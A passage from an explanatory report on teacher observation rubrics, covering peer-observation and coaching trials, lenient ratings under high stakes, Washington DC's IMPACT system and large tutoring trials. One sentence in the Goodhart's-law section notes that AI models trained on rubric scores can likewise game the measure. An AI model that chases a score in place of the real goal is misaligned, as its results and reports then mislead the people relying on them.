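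Schools also did far fewer observations than the researchers had asked for, averaging 2.3 a year for each observed teacher against a target of 6 or 12. In Schools Week's *Don't jump to conclusions on teacher peer observation*, the programme's designers described the treated schools as "barely treated". Treated and comparison schools may have differed even less than this, because Worth and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of the comparison schools had already been doing some peer observation.

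More feedback did not produce more learning. In each treated school, the researchers randomly gave one department twice the observation target of the other. That department completed nearly twice as many observations, but its students' results were almost the same. Students of teachers assigned only to observe scored 0.057 SD higher than students of teachers assigned only to be observed, although the confidence interval includes zero and the observers' students came from slightly better-off homes.

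If the programme worked, it may have been because teachers picked up ideas by watching colleagues, not because they were told their scores. The trial can't show whether the programme improved their own teaching as measured by the rubric, because only teachers in the programme received FFT scores and there were none from the comparison schools to compare them with.

### Better ratings without more learning

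Other programmes clearly improved teaching as the rubric defines it, but students did not learn more. *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge* (Garet, Heppen and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial, conducted for the US Department of Education, of a 93-hour course for fourth-grade teachers. The teachers studied the mathematics behind the elementary curriculum, analysed students' work and received feedback on videos of their own lessons.

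The course had its intended effects on the teachers. They scored 21 percentile points higher than the comparison group on a mathematics test, on average, and 23 percentile points higher (about 0.6 SD) on the part of MQI that measures the richness of the mathematics. Their students, however, scored about 2 percentile points lower than the comparison students on both the state test and a test the researchers gave. The difference was statistically significant on the state test.

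This result counts more strongly than an ordinary null result against the idea that raising richness improves achievement. If the rough MQI benchmark of 0.11 SD held for richness, a rise of 0.6 SD should have raised achievement by about 0.07 SD, but achievement fell slightly.

A later federal trial gave teachers regular feedback on their scores. *The Impact of Providing Performance Feedback to Teachers and Principals* (Garet, Wayne and colleagues, 2017) reported some improvement in classroom practice and, in the first year, a small gain in mathematics equal to about four weeks of learning. Reading scores did not rise. Because the feedback included value-added scores as well as observations, the trial doesn't show whether the rubric caused the gain.

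Yoshikawa, Leyva and colleagues (2015, *Experimental Impacts of a Teacher Professional Development Program in Chile on Preschool Classroom Quality and Child Outcomes*) ran a randomized trial of Un Buen Comienzo, a programme that gave Chilean preschool teachers two years of workshops and classroom coaching. The trial included 64 schools and 1,876 children. After one year, the programme had moderate to large effects on all three areas of CLASS: emotional support, classroom organization and instructional support. After two years, the effects on emotional support and classroom organization remained. The researchers found no significant effect on children's language or literacy.

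The Chilean result is less informative than the American mathematics trial. Based on the benchmark from older grades, a 0.6 SD rise in CLASS would increase learning by about 0.05 SD, too little for a trial of 64 schools to detect reliably. CLASS is more weakly correlated with learning in preschool, so the expected gain would be smaller. The trial does show that a ministry could see its quality ratings improve markedly without any measurable change in how well children read or speak.

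### The rate of exchange between ratings and learning

Averaging over many programmes reduces the role of chance in any one trial. Kraft, Blazar and Hogan (2018), in *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement*, pooled 60 studies of coaching, all with designs meant to isolate its effect. On average, coaching raised measures of instruction by 0.49 SD and student achievement by 0.18 SD. Dividing one by the other gives a rate of exchange:

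0.18 ÷ 0.49 = 0.37 SD of achievement for each SD of instruction

Coaching may help students in ways the rubric doesn't measure, so we can't conclude that any programme that raises rubric scores by one SD will raise achievement by 0.37 SD. For example, a coach may supply better lesson plans, explain the mathematics or restore a tired teacher's enthusiasm. Any learning that results counts towards the 0.18 SD gain in achievement, but the rubric may record none of the changes that produced it.

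The ratio of 0.37 is too high to be the effect of the scored practices, at least on MET's figures. Suppose FFT captured everything that makes a mathematics teacher effective, so that a noise-free score correlated perfectly with underlying value-added. Raising a teacher's FFT score by one SD would then raise achievement by 0.137 ÷ √0.40, or 0.22 SD. The higher ratio means either that coaching helps students in ways the ratings don't capture or that the two averages aren't comparable.

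Both are likely. Some of the pooled studies measured only instruction or only achievement, so the averages partly describe different programmes. A test that closely matches what the coaches worked on will show larger gains than a state test, which pushes the ratio up. Teachers may also learn to display the practices when they are observed, which raises the measured effect on instruction and pushes the ratio down.

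The table compares the gains in achievement with the gains that the MET benchmarks would predict from the rise in rubric scores. For the coaching average, one end of the range uses the FFT benchmark and the other uses the MQI benchmark.

| Programme | Rise in rubric score | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-matched pairs in Tennessee, all 19 skills | 0.05 SD | 0.003 SD | 0.12 SD |
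| US mathematics course, richness score | 0.6 SD | 0.07 SD | −0.05 SD |
| Average of coaching studies | 0.49 SD | 0.03 to 0.05 SD | 0.18 SD |

The programme with the smallest rise in ratings produced a sizeable gain in learning, and the one with the largest rise produced none. Three rows can't establish a pattern, but they show that assuming a given rise in ratings always produces the same gain in learning can badly mislead someone planning a programme.

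A better test is whether the programmes that improve instruction most also improve achievement most. Gonzalez, Lynch and Hill examined this in a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments with training programmes for mathematics and science teachers. Programmes with larger effects on classroom instruction tended to have larger effects on student achievement.

This link is some evidence that improving the practices a rubric rates can increase learning, because a rubric full of irrelevant practices would be unlikely to produce it. But it doesn't prove it, because researchers randomly assigned teachers within each experiment, not how much each programme changed instruction. A long, well-run programme with good teaching materials may change instruction more and also help students directly through the materials.

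### Why learning may not follow the score

When ratings rise and results don't, the rubric may reward the wrong practices. The American mathematics course fits this explanation best, since its teachers improved substantially on richness but their students did no better on either of two tests. A teacher who spends longer explaining why a procedure works also leaves students less time to practise it. *Teachers' use of class time and student achievement* (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2022) linked more practice time to higher mathematics scores, so a teacher might raise her rating while her students lose useful practice.

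For most null results, the more likely explanation is that teaching changed too little for the trial to detect the effect on learning. A small effect can still be worth having if the programme is cheap and reaches many students. Pairing colleagues requires little besides their time, whereas Cincinnati's evaluations cost about $7,500 per teacher evaluated.

Timing can also hide a gain. A trial that had stopped after the first year of CLASS coaching would have recorded a failure.

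A state test may also miss some of what students have learned, as the results of MET's written reading test suggested. A programme that improved discussion could help students write better without raising their state scores. This may partly explain why Cincinnati's evaluations did not raise reading scores. The explanation is weaker for the mathematics course, because researchers also gave their own test and still found no gain.

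Finally, the successful programmes may have worked because of something the rubric doesn't score. Tennessee's weak teachers may have borrowed lesson plans from their partners, although Papay and colleagues found no clear sign that pairs who taught the same subject or grade gained more. Teachers in the English trial may have copied how a colleague divided up the lesson, which might raise students' scores without improving teaching as the rubric defines it.

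To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the parts of a programme independently. One group of teachers could receive lesson plans, another feedback on questioning, and a third both, with observers who don't know which teachers are in which group. If only the groups with feedback improved on questioning, and only their students learned more, there would be much stronger evidence that improving questioning increases learning. Such a trial would need far more schools than any trial described here, because each part of the programme is likely to have a smaller effect than the whole.

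## Watching what happens when the score has consequences

No teacher's pay or job depended on the MET scores, but many districts adopted rubrics like FFT to help decide which teachers to keep and promote and how much to pay them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target. This problem also affects AI models trained on rubric scores.

Suppose a district decides to dismiss any teacher who scores below 2 on FFT. A principal who would have given a 1.8 may now give a 2.1 to avoid a dismissal. The teacher may prepare an unusually good lesson for the principal's visit. She may also put more effort into questioning, which the rubric covers, and less into talking to parents, which the observer never sees.

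Leniency and special effort for the visit both add something to the score that has nothing to do with everyday teaching:

score = usual teaching + extra effort for the visit + leniency + noise

If these additions are the same for every teacher, the ranking doesn't change, but fewer teachers fall below a fixed cut-off. If weaker teachers get larger additions, the gaps between teachers shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining differences. When teachers shift effort to the scored practices, their usual teaching changes. The score may then describe those practices accurately but be a worse guide to the rest of the job.

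### Raters avoid low ratings

In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a US education non-profit, found that most districts rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory, although 81 per cent of administrators could name an ineffective teacher in their school. The Obama administration then offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants through its Race to the Top programme, partly to persuade them to evaluate teachers more rigorously.

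Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected teacher ratings from 24 states that had adopted new evaluation systems. In the median state, only about 3 per cent of teachers were rated below proficient, though the share ranged from 0.7 to 28.7 per cent across states. Across all 24, fewer than 0.5 per cent of teachers got the lowest rating.

To test whether low ratings were rare because few teachers were weak, Kraft and Gilmour asked evaluators in a large urban district what percentage of teachers in their schools they considered below proficient, and what percentage they expected would be rated that way. They compared the answers with the actual ratings.

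| Teachers below proficient | First year of the new system | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluators' own judgement | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| In the ratings they expected | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the actual ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Fewer than half of the district's evaluators answered the first survey, so the first-year figures may not represent all of them. Nearly everyone in the third-year sample answered, and the gap was still large.

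A low rating made extra work for the evaluator, who had to write a detailed improvement plan and return for two to four unannounced observations. According to the Fordham Institute, principals also mentioned the discomfort of telling a teacher she was doing badly, and worried that a disproportionate number of non-white teachers would get low ratings. Twice as many teachers were rated "needs improvement" at mid-year as at the end of the year, when ratings had greater consequences. Some teachers may have improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour's interviews suggested that the higher stakes were the main reason for the drop.

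Grissom and Loeb (2017), in *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, compared the confidential and official ratings that principals gave the same teachers. They interviewed 98 principals in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and asked each to rate three or four teachers confidentially on a six-point scale. The official ratings, which could lead to a teacher's dismissal, used a four-point scale on which 3 meant "effective". Fourteen teachers got a 1 or 2 for classroom effectiveness in the interviews, but their official scores averaged about 3.2.

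This leniency distorted the ranking of teachers much less. The table shows each kind of rating's correlation with value-added, corrected for noise in both.

| Value-added measure | Mathematics, confidential | Mathematics, official | Reading, confidential | Reading, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all years | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2011–12 only | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 2011–12, estimated with extra weight on recent years | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

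The confidential ratings correlated more strongly with value-added on two of the three mathematics measures and less strongly on the third. Only about 150 of the teachers in the interviews had value-added scores, so chance could explain differences of this size. The official ratings apparently kept most of their information about who raised test scores, even though nearly all of them were 3s and 4s. A district could still use them to rank teachers, but a rule that dismissed anyone below "effective" would miss most of the teachers whom principals privately considered weak. Principals may have known how these teachers' earlier students had done on tests, which would raise both sets of correlations.

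### Teachers work differently when a visit is likely

Lessons may be different when an observer is in the room. Washington DC's evaluation system, IMPACT, lets researchers study the difference because its observers arrive unannounced, at times determined partly by chance. For example, a teacher who has just been observed may not expect another visit for a while.

*Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?* (Phipps, 2024) used this variation to compare teaching under stronger and weaker monitoring. As monitoring intensified, teachers gave more individualized instruction and emphasized higher-level learning more. When teachers were unmonitored, their students had lower test scores and more suspensions.

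So teachers changed their work when they expected an observer, and students benefited, which suggests the change wasn't only for show. Feedback from earlier visits can't easily explain the pattern, since teachers would still have that feedback after monitoring stopped. The result adds some evidence that better teaching, by the rubric's definition, causes more learning, although teachers expecting a visit may also prepare better in ways the rubric doesn't score.

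Observation scores probably overstate the quality of everyday teaching, and they could also mislead a district about who teaches best. A teacher who performs at 3.0 all year would rank below one who usually performs at 2.5 but reaches 3.2 whenever a visit is likely.

### Effort moves to whatever is scored

Rewards often raise the measure they depend on, as many experiments and quasi-experiments have found (Taylor 2022, *Teacher Evaluation and Training*). It is harder to tell whether teachers neglected something else to achieve these increases. For observation rubrics, there is less evidence of such neglect than of lenient scoring.

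Other school targets provide clearer examples. The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 US law, required states to bring every student to proficiency by 2014. Some states responded by lowering their standards for proficiency, according to Gitomer and Marshall in *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States*. In DC, school leaders manipulated attendance and course-credit records to meet school targets, as Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019) note in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*. Those records did not count towards teachers' IMPACT scores, and the researchers knew of no similar manipulation of those scores.

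Evaluation reform also changed how principals spent their time. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which administrators had too little time for frequent observations and feedback meetings and prioritized the paperwork, which districts could monitor more easily.

Researchers can detect this kind of shift by checking an outcome that carries no reward. If scores rise on the state test but not on a test with no consequences, schools may have been teaching to the state test.

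### Reforms in 44 states

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and DC overhauled teacher evaluation. Because they did so in different years, Bleiberg and colleagues could estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences design.

1. They measured how student achievement changed in a state's school districts after the state required the new evaluations.
2. They measured the change over the same period in states that had not reformed, including six that never did.
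3. They subtracted the second change from the first.

The method assumes that, without the reforms, achievement in the two groups would have followed the same trend. Their trends were similar before the reforms, which supports the assumption.

The estimated effect was −0.008 SD in mathematics and −0.010 SD in English. The standard errors give 95 per cent confidence intervals of about −0.031 to 0.015 SD for mathematics and −0.029 to 0.009 SD for English. The researchers also found no gain on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test with no consequences for schools. The journal version, published two years later (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), rules out average gains as small as 0.017 SD in achievement and 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrolment.

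These results are precise enough to show that the reforms did not achieve what their supporters hoped. They are weaker evidence on whether the rubrics describe good teaching. On the MET benchmark, raising FFT scores by one SD should raise mathematics achievement by about 0.065 SD. For achievement to rise by 0.017 SD, the average teacher's score would therefore have to rise by 0.017 ÷ 0.065, or about 0.26 SD. If teaching improved by less than that, the national study could have found no effect even if every practice in the rubric helped students learn.

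Dismissals could not have made much difference either. Few states dismissed many teachers, and simulations that Bleiberg and colleagues cite suggest that replacing the weakest 10 to 20 per cent of new teachers would raise achievement by only 0.01 to 0.02 SD.

More demanding systems did not clearly do better. The researchers counted how many of ten recommended features, such as multiple observations or bonuses, each state required. States with seven or more showed no significant gains, although the estimates do not rule out a benefit of up to about 0.04 SD. In states with only two features, English scores fell by an estimated 0.04 SD (95 per cent interval −0.07 to −0.01).

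The Hechinger Report, covering an earlier version of the study, wrote that the reforms had worked very well in about half a dozen states and that performance had fallen in about as many others. But with so many states, chance and other policies would produce some large rises and falls even if evaluation had no effect anywhere.

Bleiberg and colleagues also examined two states and four districts, including Tennessee and DC, that the National Council on Teacher Quality, a US policy group, had named as exemplary. Achievement there rose by 0.09 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in English, but these gains were only marginally statistically significant. The council had chosen these places partly because their results were improving, so the comparison can't show that evaluation caused the gains.

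A better-funded programme was also disappointing. The Gates Foundation, which paid for the MET project, backed Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, a $575 million effort to improve teacher evaluation in three large districts and four charter school organisations. According to Bleiberg and colleagues, RAND's 2018 evaluation found that student achievement and graduation rates were largely unchanged after five years.

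### Washington DC's IMPACT system

DC's public schools introduced IMPACT in 2009. Observations made up 75 per cent of the overall score for the roughly 80 per cent of general education teachers whose grades or subjects had no value-added scores. Principals and outside "master educators" scored lessons on nine aspects of teaching, up to five times a year. The district dismissed any teacher with one "ineffective" rating or two "minimally effective" ratings in a row, and paid large bonuses to "highly effective" teachers.

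Dee and colleagues studied how the threat of dismissal affected teachers after DC raised its standards in 2012. A teacher who scored 249 points was rated "minimally effective" and had one year to improve, while a teacher who scored 250 was rated "developing" and had two. Teachers just above and just below the line should be alike in other respects, so the researchers could attribute a sudden difference in their later behaviour to the threat, a method called regression discontinuity design.

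Teachers just below the line were about 11 percentage points less likely to return the next year, an increase in departures of about 40 per cent. Those who did return scored about 12 points (0.27 SD) higher than they otherwise would have. The effect on scores is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for a curved relationship between one year's score and the next.

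A more distant threat had a different effect. Teachers just below the line between "developing" and "effective" were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave within a year and at least 10 points more likely within two. Among those who stayed, the lower rating had no detectable effect on later scores.

Since the outcome was the next year's IMPACT score, Goodhart's law could explain the improvement. Principals might have scored teachers in danger more generously, or those teachers might have performed for observers. Earlier research on IMPACT, summarised by Dee and colleagues, makes the first explanation unlikely. In the system's first years, scores from outside raters rose about as much as those from principals, and part of the improvement came from value-added scores. In the later period, observation scores improved, but too few of the teachers had value-added scores to show whether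 students learned more.

The What Works Clearinghouse (2014) found that a 2013 paper on IMPACT did not meet its standards because the paper lacked the information needed to check whether the teachers being compared were similar. Dee and colleagues ran such checks on the later data and found no sign that teachers or principals had manipulated scores near the cutoffs.

The strongest evidence that students benefited concerns the teachers who left. Dee and colleagues cite research finding that the teachers who replaced low performers were substantially better at raising achievement. This advantage may have shrunk as the weakest teachers left. In the early years, new teachers averaged 281 IMPACT points and departing teachers 271. After the 2012 changes, new teachers averaged 294 and departing teachers 296.

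Dee and Wyckoff suggest in *A Lasting Impact* that IMPACT probably helped DC become the fastest-improving large urban school system on the NAEP. This improvement is weaker evidence than the comparisons around the cut-offs, because DC's schools were also changing in other ways after the mayor took control of them in 2007.

### Why DC may be different

Education Week (2019) reports that DC's school district fired hundreds of teachers under IMPACT, its teacher rating system. By contrast, states that linked pay to evaluations often offered bonuses of only a few hundred to a thousand dollars, and most teachers qualified.

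But consequences alone can't explain DC's success, because they also give principals a reason to be lenient. The district Kraft and Gilmour studied also had a route to dismissal, but its evaluators avoided using it. After 2012, nearly 30 per cent of DC's teachers were below "effective", about ten times the share below proficient in the median state. The share was this high partly because DC had just moved the lower half of its "effective" range into the new "developing" category.

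Outside raters may have kept DC's scores accurate. They typically did 40 per cent of the observations, didn't know a teacher's previous ratings and didn't have to work with her afterwards. Evidence from elsewhere also favours outside raters. In a Chicago pilot that Grissom and Loeb describe, principals gave the top rating much more often than outside observers scoring the same lesson. Cincinnati's evaluations, which raised students' mathematics scores, relied mainly on teachers from other schools. Bleiberg and colleagues cite a study in which France's national inspectors also improved teachers' results. Tennessee is a possible counterexample, because school leaders there rate their own teachers and put 62 per cent of them above proficient, yet the state is on the list of exemplary systems.

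Combining several measures is a less convincing explanation for why IMPACT worked, because most teachers had no value-added score and their ratings still depended mainly on observation. However, the design limited each principal's influence. The principal's observations typically counted for no more than 45 per cent of the total, and the district calculated the rating from the points. In Kraft and Gilmour's district, by contrast, the evaluator chose the overall rating directly.

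DC may also have found it easier than other places to replace the teachers it lost. Bleiberg and colleagues warn that many districts can't count on a ready supply of new teachers of average ability.

### Did the reforms test the rubric or the politics?

Supporters of evaluation argue that most states never carried out the reforms as designed, which would make the national results mainly evidence about politics and budgets. Matthew Kraft, in an announcement from Brown University (2017), blamed top-down design and "rushed and under-resourced implementation". Dee and colleagues note that RAND also found "incomplete implementation" in the Gates-funded programme. Teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states, and most districts left the observations to principals instead of hiring specialists.

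Districts did make substantial changes, though. In a federal survey, 76 per cent of district leaders said they had implemented the reforms with moderate or high quality. By 2019, 91 per cent of large districts required that teachers receive feedback, and 61 per cent used evaluations as a criterion for dismissal.

Some critics blame the measures instead. Mark Dynarski argues in Education Next's *Teacher Observations Have Been a Waste of Time and Money* that observation scores are too weakly related to learning for any system built on them to work. He estimates that the time administrators spend on observations costs $1.4 billion a year. Gitomer and Marshall likewise argue that the research was never strong enough to justify national reform.

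The national results can't settle this dispute because they don't show how much teaching changed. The Miami-Dade ratings are more direct evidence about scores with consequences, and they partly support the defenders. High stakes made the ratings lenient without clearly weakening their link with value-added, but that link was already weak.

Hess (2023), in *Teacher-Evaluation Policies Have Flopped. Where Did They Go Wrong?*, rejects the whole defence because there is "no such thing as an 'implementation problem'". He argues that reformers should judge an idea by what happens when ordinary schools adopt it. This is the right test for a state deciding whether to attach consequences to a rubric. Principals' reluctance to give low ratings is a predictable result of the policy, so the state should count it among the policy's effects.

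Even DC changed its original design. The chancellor who introduced IMPACT resigned a year later, after the mayor who had appointed her lost re-election. Education Week reported that by August 2017 the district had cut the number of observations and assigned them all to principals. Dee and colleagues' data end in 2015–16, so their results don't show whether the improvements lasted without outside raters.

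## Measuring the outcome directly in tutoring trials

A school doesn't need to rate tutoring sessions to find out whether they work. If it assigns places by lottery and the tutored students then score higher than those who didn't get a place, the tutoring worked, even if every observer found the sessions dull.

Tutoring is easy to study this way because it supplements ordinary lessons, so a school can give it to some students and not to their classmates. Researchers have run hundreds of such trials. Their results help us judge how large the differences between highly rated and poorly rated teachers are. They also show whether programmes that follow the accepted rules for good tutoring get the intended results.

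### How large the effects are

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom publicized small experiments by two doctoral students in which one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by about 2 SD compared with ordinary classes. Later trials found much smaller effects. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 studies and estimated an average gain of 0.37 SD. The 2024 journal version lowered this to about 0.29 SD.

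Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) gathered 265 randomized trials in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* and found an average effect of 0.42 SD, but they doubted that a school district could expect that much. Most of the programmes served fewer than 100 students, and about half of the studies tested reading tutoring in the early grades. Results also varied so much that the predicted range for any single programme ran from −0.31 to 1.16 SD.

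*What Impacts Should We Expect From Tutoring at Scale?*, published in a journal in June 2026, therefore focused on the trials that most resembled what US districts were planning. Leaving out tests that researchers had written themselves reduced the average effect by 0.07 SD, and leaving out other countries reduced it by 0.03 SD. Programme size mattered much more. Programmes that offered tutoring to fewer than 100 students raised scores by 0.55 SD, compared with 0.32 SD for those with 100 to 399 students, 0.25 SD for those with 400 to 999 and 0.14 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Among US programmes judged on standardized tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more, between a third and a half of the overall average. The estimate for the largest programmes is imprecise because only nine trials in the whole collection were that big.

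Non-randomised studies of large public programmes generally report even smaller effects. Kraft and colleagues cite an evaluation of eight US districts in 2022–23 that found gains of 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither statistically significant. England's National Tutoring Programme raised primary students' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English, but had no effect on students in years 10 and 11. A statewide programme in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect.

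The largest recent trial is the Personalized Learning Initiative, which the University of Chicago Education Lab runs with the research organization MDRC. In *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023–24 results for 16,435 students from six school districts, a charter school network and schools across New Mexico. Some students got standard high-dosage tutoring, usually in groups of four, at about $2,000 per student. Others got a cheaper version, at about $1,200 per student, usually in groups of eight with some of the work done on educational software. A third group got neither.

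Not every student who won a place used it, so the researchers calculated the effect in two ways. Students whom they assigned to standard tutoring scored 0.046 SD higher than the comparison group, whether or not they attended. About 86 per cent of them went to at least one session, as did nearly 3 per cent of the comparison group. If the whole difference comes from the students who attended, the effect on them is larger:

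effect of taking part = 0.046 ÷ (0.860 − 0.028) = 0.055 SD

For the cheaper version, the same calculation gives 0.085 SD. The report rounds the two results to a range of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, or one to two months of learning. The project's earlier results were much better. K-12 Dive reported that students in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia, gained two-thirds of a school year in mathematics in 2022–23, but those were only two of the eight sites, and the later average covers many more places.

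The table compares these effects with the gap in learning between students of MET mathematics teachers rated in the top and bottom quarters on FFT.

| Comparison | Difference in students' scores |
|---|---|
| Experiments that Bloom cited in 1984 | 2 SD |
| Kraft and colleagues, all 265 trials | 0.42 SD |
| Nickow and colleagues, working paper | 0.37 SD |
| Kraft and colleagues, US programmes for 400 to 999 students | 0.21 SD |
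| Kraft and colleagues, US programmes for 1,000 or more | 0.16 SD |
| Bhatt and colleagues, cheaper tutoring | 0.085 SD |
| Top and bottom quarters of teachers on FFT | 0.07 SD |
| Bhatt and colleagues, standard tutoring | 0.055 SD |

The FFT gap is about as large as the effect of tutoring in the Chicago study, though much smaller than Bloom's 2 SD. If the whole gap is due to better teaching, having a top-quarter teacher instead of a bottom-quarter one helps a student about as much as a year in one of these programmes. The comparison is rough because only the tutoring effects come from random assignment. A school can also buy more tutoring, but it can't give every student a top-quarter teacher.

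### Why larger programmes have smaller effects

Part of the decline may come from how researchers calculate effect sizes. They often divide the gain in test points by the SD of scores among the students in the trial. Suppose tutoring adds 3 points. If scores across the state have an SD of 15, the effect is 0.20 SD. If a small programme takes only students with similarly low scores, their SD might be 10, and the same 3 points would count as 0.30 SD. Kraft and colleagues think this probably inflates the averages somewhat and may inflate small programmes' results the most.

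Researchers may also be less likely to publish small trials that find nothing, but the evidence for this is mixed. Peer-reviewed studies reported an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for working papers and other reports. But those papers and reports tend to be newer, and newer studies generally find smaller effects. Tests also showed little sign that an unusual number of results had just reached statistical significance, which would suggest that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get there.

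Large programmes were also about 10 percentage points less likely than small ones to offer one-to-one tutoring, and those with at least 1,000 students planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours in programmes for 100 to 399 students. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for these and other recorded features, the link between size and effect weakened by about 30 per cent, so most of the decline in effect has some other cause.

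Small programmes may get better results because they pick the students who benefit most. They served larger shares of low-income students, English learners and students in special education. Another possible explanation is that programmes become harder to run well as they grow. A motivated principal can make sure 40 students turn up to their sessions, but a district office can't easily do the same for 4,000. Few trials measured how well staff carried out the plan, so this second explanation rests mainly on surveys and interviews.

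### Do programmes that meet the standards get the results?

Tutoring has its own process standards. UChicago Education Lab's *Personalized Learning* page recommends at least 30 minutes of individualized teaching on three or more days a week. Kraft and colleagues tested a longer list of features that earlier research had recommended:

- The tutoring takes place in person, at school and during the school day.
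- Each tutor has no more than three students at a time.
- Sessions take place at least three times a week and add up to at least 15 hours.
- The programme gives tutors a curriculum to follow.

Unlike FFT, this list requires almost no judgement. Two inspectors should nearly always agree about whether a group has three students, so reliability is hardly a concern. But the list doesn't cover whether the tutor explains fractions clearly.

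Larger programmes had smaller effects, but the drop was less steep among programmes with all of these features. Compared with programmes for fewer than 100 students, those for 100 to 399 had effects 42 per cent smaller in the full sample and 18 per cent smaller among programmes with every feature. For programmes with 400 to 999 students, the drop was 54 per cent in the full sample and 44 per cent among those with every feature. In the most relevant subset, recent US studies using standardized tests, effects didn't shrink up to 1,000 students. Beyond that size, only one programme in the collection had every feature, so nobody knows whether having them all limits the drop in the largest programmes.

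However, nobody assigned the items on the list to programmes at random. A district that can fit three sessions a week into the school day may also hire better tutors and track attendance more closely. The items would then be signs of a well-run programme rather than the reason it succeeds, just as good questioning might be a sign that a teacher knows the subject.

Individual programme features predict results poorly. Average effects were 0.43 SD for one-to-one tutoring, 0.41 SD for pairs, 0.30 SD for groups of three and 0.34 SD for groups of four. Programmes that planned more than 60 hours of tutoring had the smallest effects, possibly because they took on the students who were struggling most. Nickow and colleagues found that teachers and other trained staff got better results than volunteers and parents. But Kraft and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other features, teachers outperformed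 peer tutors by only 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assign students to different versions of the same programme. Kraft and colleagues found ten that varied group size. Smaller groups usually did better, but the differences were often small and mostly not statistically significant. Four trials varied the number of hours, for example 36 against 72, and more often than not the students with more hours gained more. The researchers knew of no trial that had directly compared online and in-person tutoring. These results support the standards' preference for smaller groups and more hours, but not their exact limits, such as three students per group rather than four.

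The Chicago study also gives little support to strict limits. The cheaper model, which used larger groups, had a slightly higher average effect than the standard one. The difference could be due to chance, and the two averages come from partly different sites, since Miami and New Mexico offered only the standard model. Still, the standard model's extra $800 per student produced no visible gain in learning.

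*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tutors should approach students or wait for them to ask for help. At a US middle school, 635 students practised mathematics on adaptive software, and remote human tutors joined in the spring. The tutors approached students whose earlier test scores were below the median for their grade, while students above it had to ask for help. Students' growth on a standardized test was 61 per cent higher with tutoring than in the period with software alone. But all students had access to tutors in the spring, so other changes during the year may have contributed. Among students close to the median, who were similar in other respects, being approached made no significant difference to growth.

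### Hours planned and hours delivered

Bhatt and colleagues blame the disappointing results mainly on a lack of tutoring time. The design called for three 30-minute sessions a week. Students who attended standard tutoring received about 17 hours over the year, or 11 to 12 weeks of the planned schedule. Students in the cheaper version received about 13. In two earlier trials of programmes run by Saga Education, a US tutoring organization, students received between 34 and 82 hours.

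The researchers argue that students learned about as much per minute as in those earlier trials, so more minutes should produce larger gains. A rough calculation supports this. Gurung and colleagues give effects of 0.26 SD for Saga's daily tutoring and 0.23 SD for a version in which students alternated between a tutor and software. The calculation assumes that the 82 hours are for the daily programme and the 34 are for the alternating one.

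| Programme | Hours received | Effect | Effect per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga, daily tutoring | 82 | 0.26 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Standard tutoring, 2023–24 | 17 | 0.055 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Saga, alternating with software | 34 | 0.23 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Cheaper tutoring, 2023–24 | 13 | 0.085 SD | 0.06 SD |

The rates match closely within each type of programme, as we would expect if hours explained the shortfall, but four averages from different places can't prove that they did. The report also fits an upward-sloping line to the sites' gains and scheduled minutes, but the researchers made the line pass through zero minutes and zero gain. Such a line slopes upward whenever the average effect is positive, even if sites with more tutoring did no better than sites with less.

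Other evidence on hours, like teacher ratings, may reflect differences between students. Gurung and colleagues describe a trial of virtual tutoring that had an effect of 0.05 SD overall but 0.26 SD among students who completed the recommended hours. Those students may have been more motivated, or had parents who made sure they logged on, and might have done well without a tutor.

Youth Policy Lab's *Impacts of a Virtual Tutoring Model to Support Elementary Math Skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the Cignition programme. Only 27 per cent of the students offered tutoring reached the goal of 50 hours, and the overall effect was small and not statistically significant. At one site, 93 per cent reached the goal and the effect was 0.49 SD, but the site had only 31 students, so the estimate is very uncertain. Students across the study received an average of 35.9 hours, about twice as many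 as in Chicago's standard model, and still showed no clear gain, so a shortage of hours can't fully explain weak results everywhere.

Schools may struggle to provide more hours of tutoring even if the extra hours would help. Tutoring providers told Bhatt and colleagues that schools had too many competing demands on the school day. A study based on interviews with 36 educators, summarized in NSSA's *Research in Progress to Better Understand High-Impact Tutoring* (2026), found that programmes worked better when they fitted the school's existing staff, timetable and curriculum. Money is another limit. In a survey of 35 districts, 40 per cent expected to run smaller programmes in 2025–26, after federal pandemic aid had ended.

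### Tutor CoPilot

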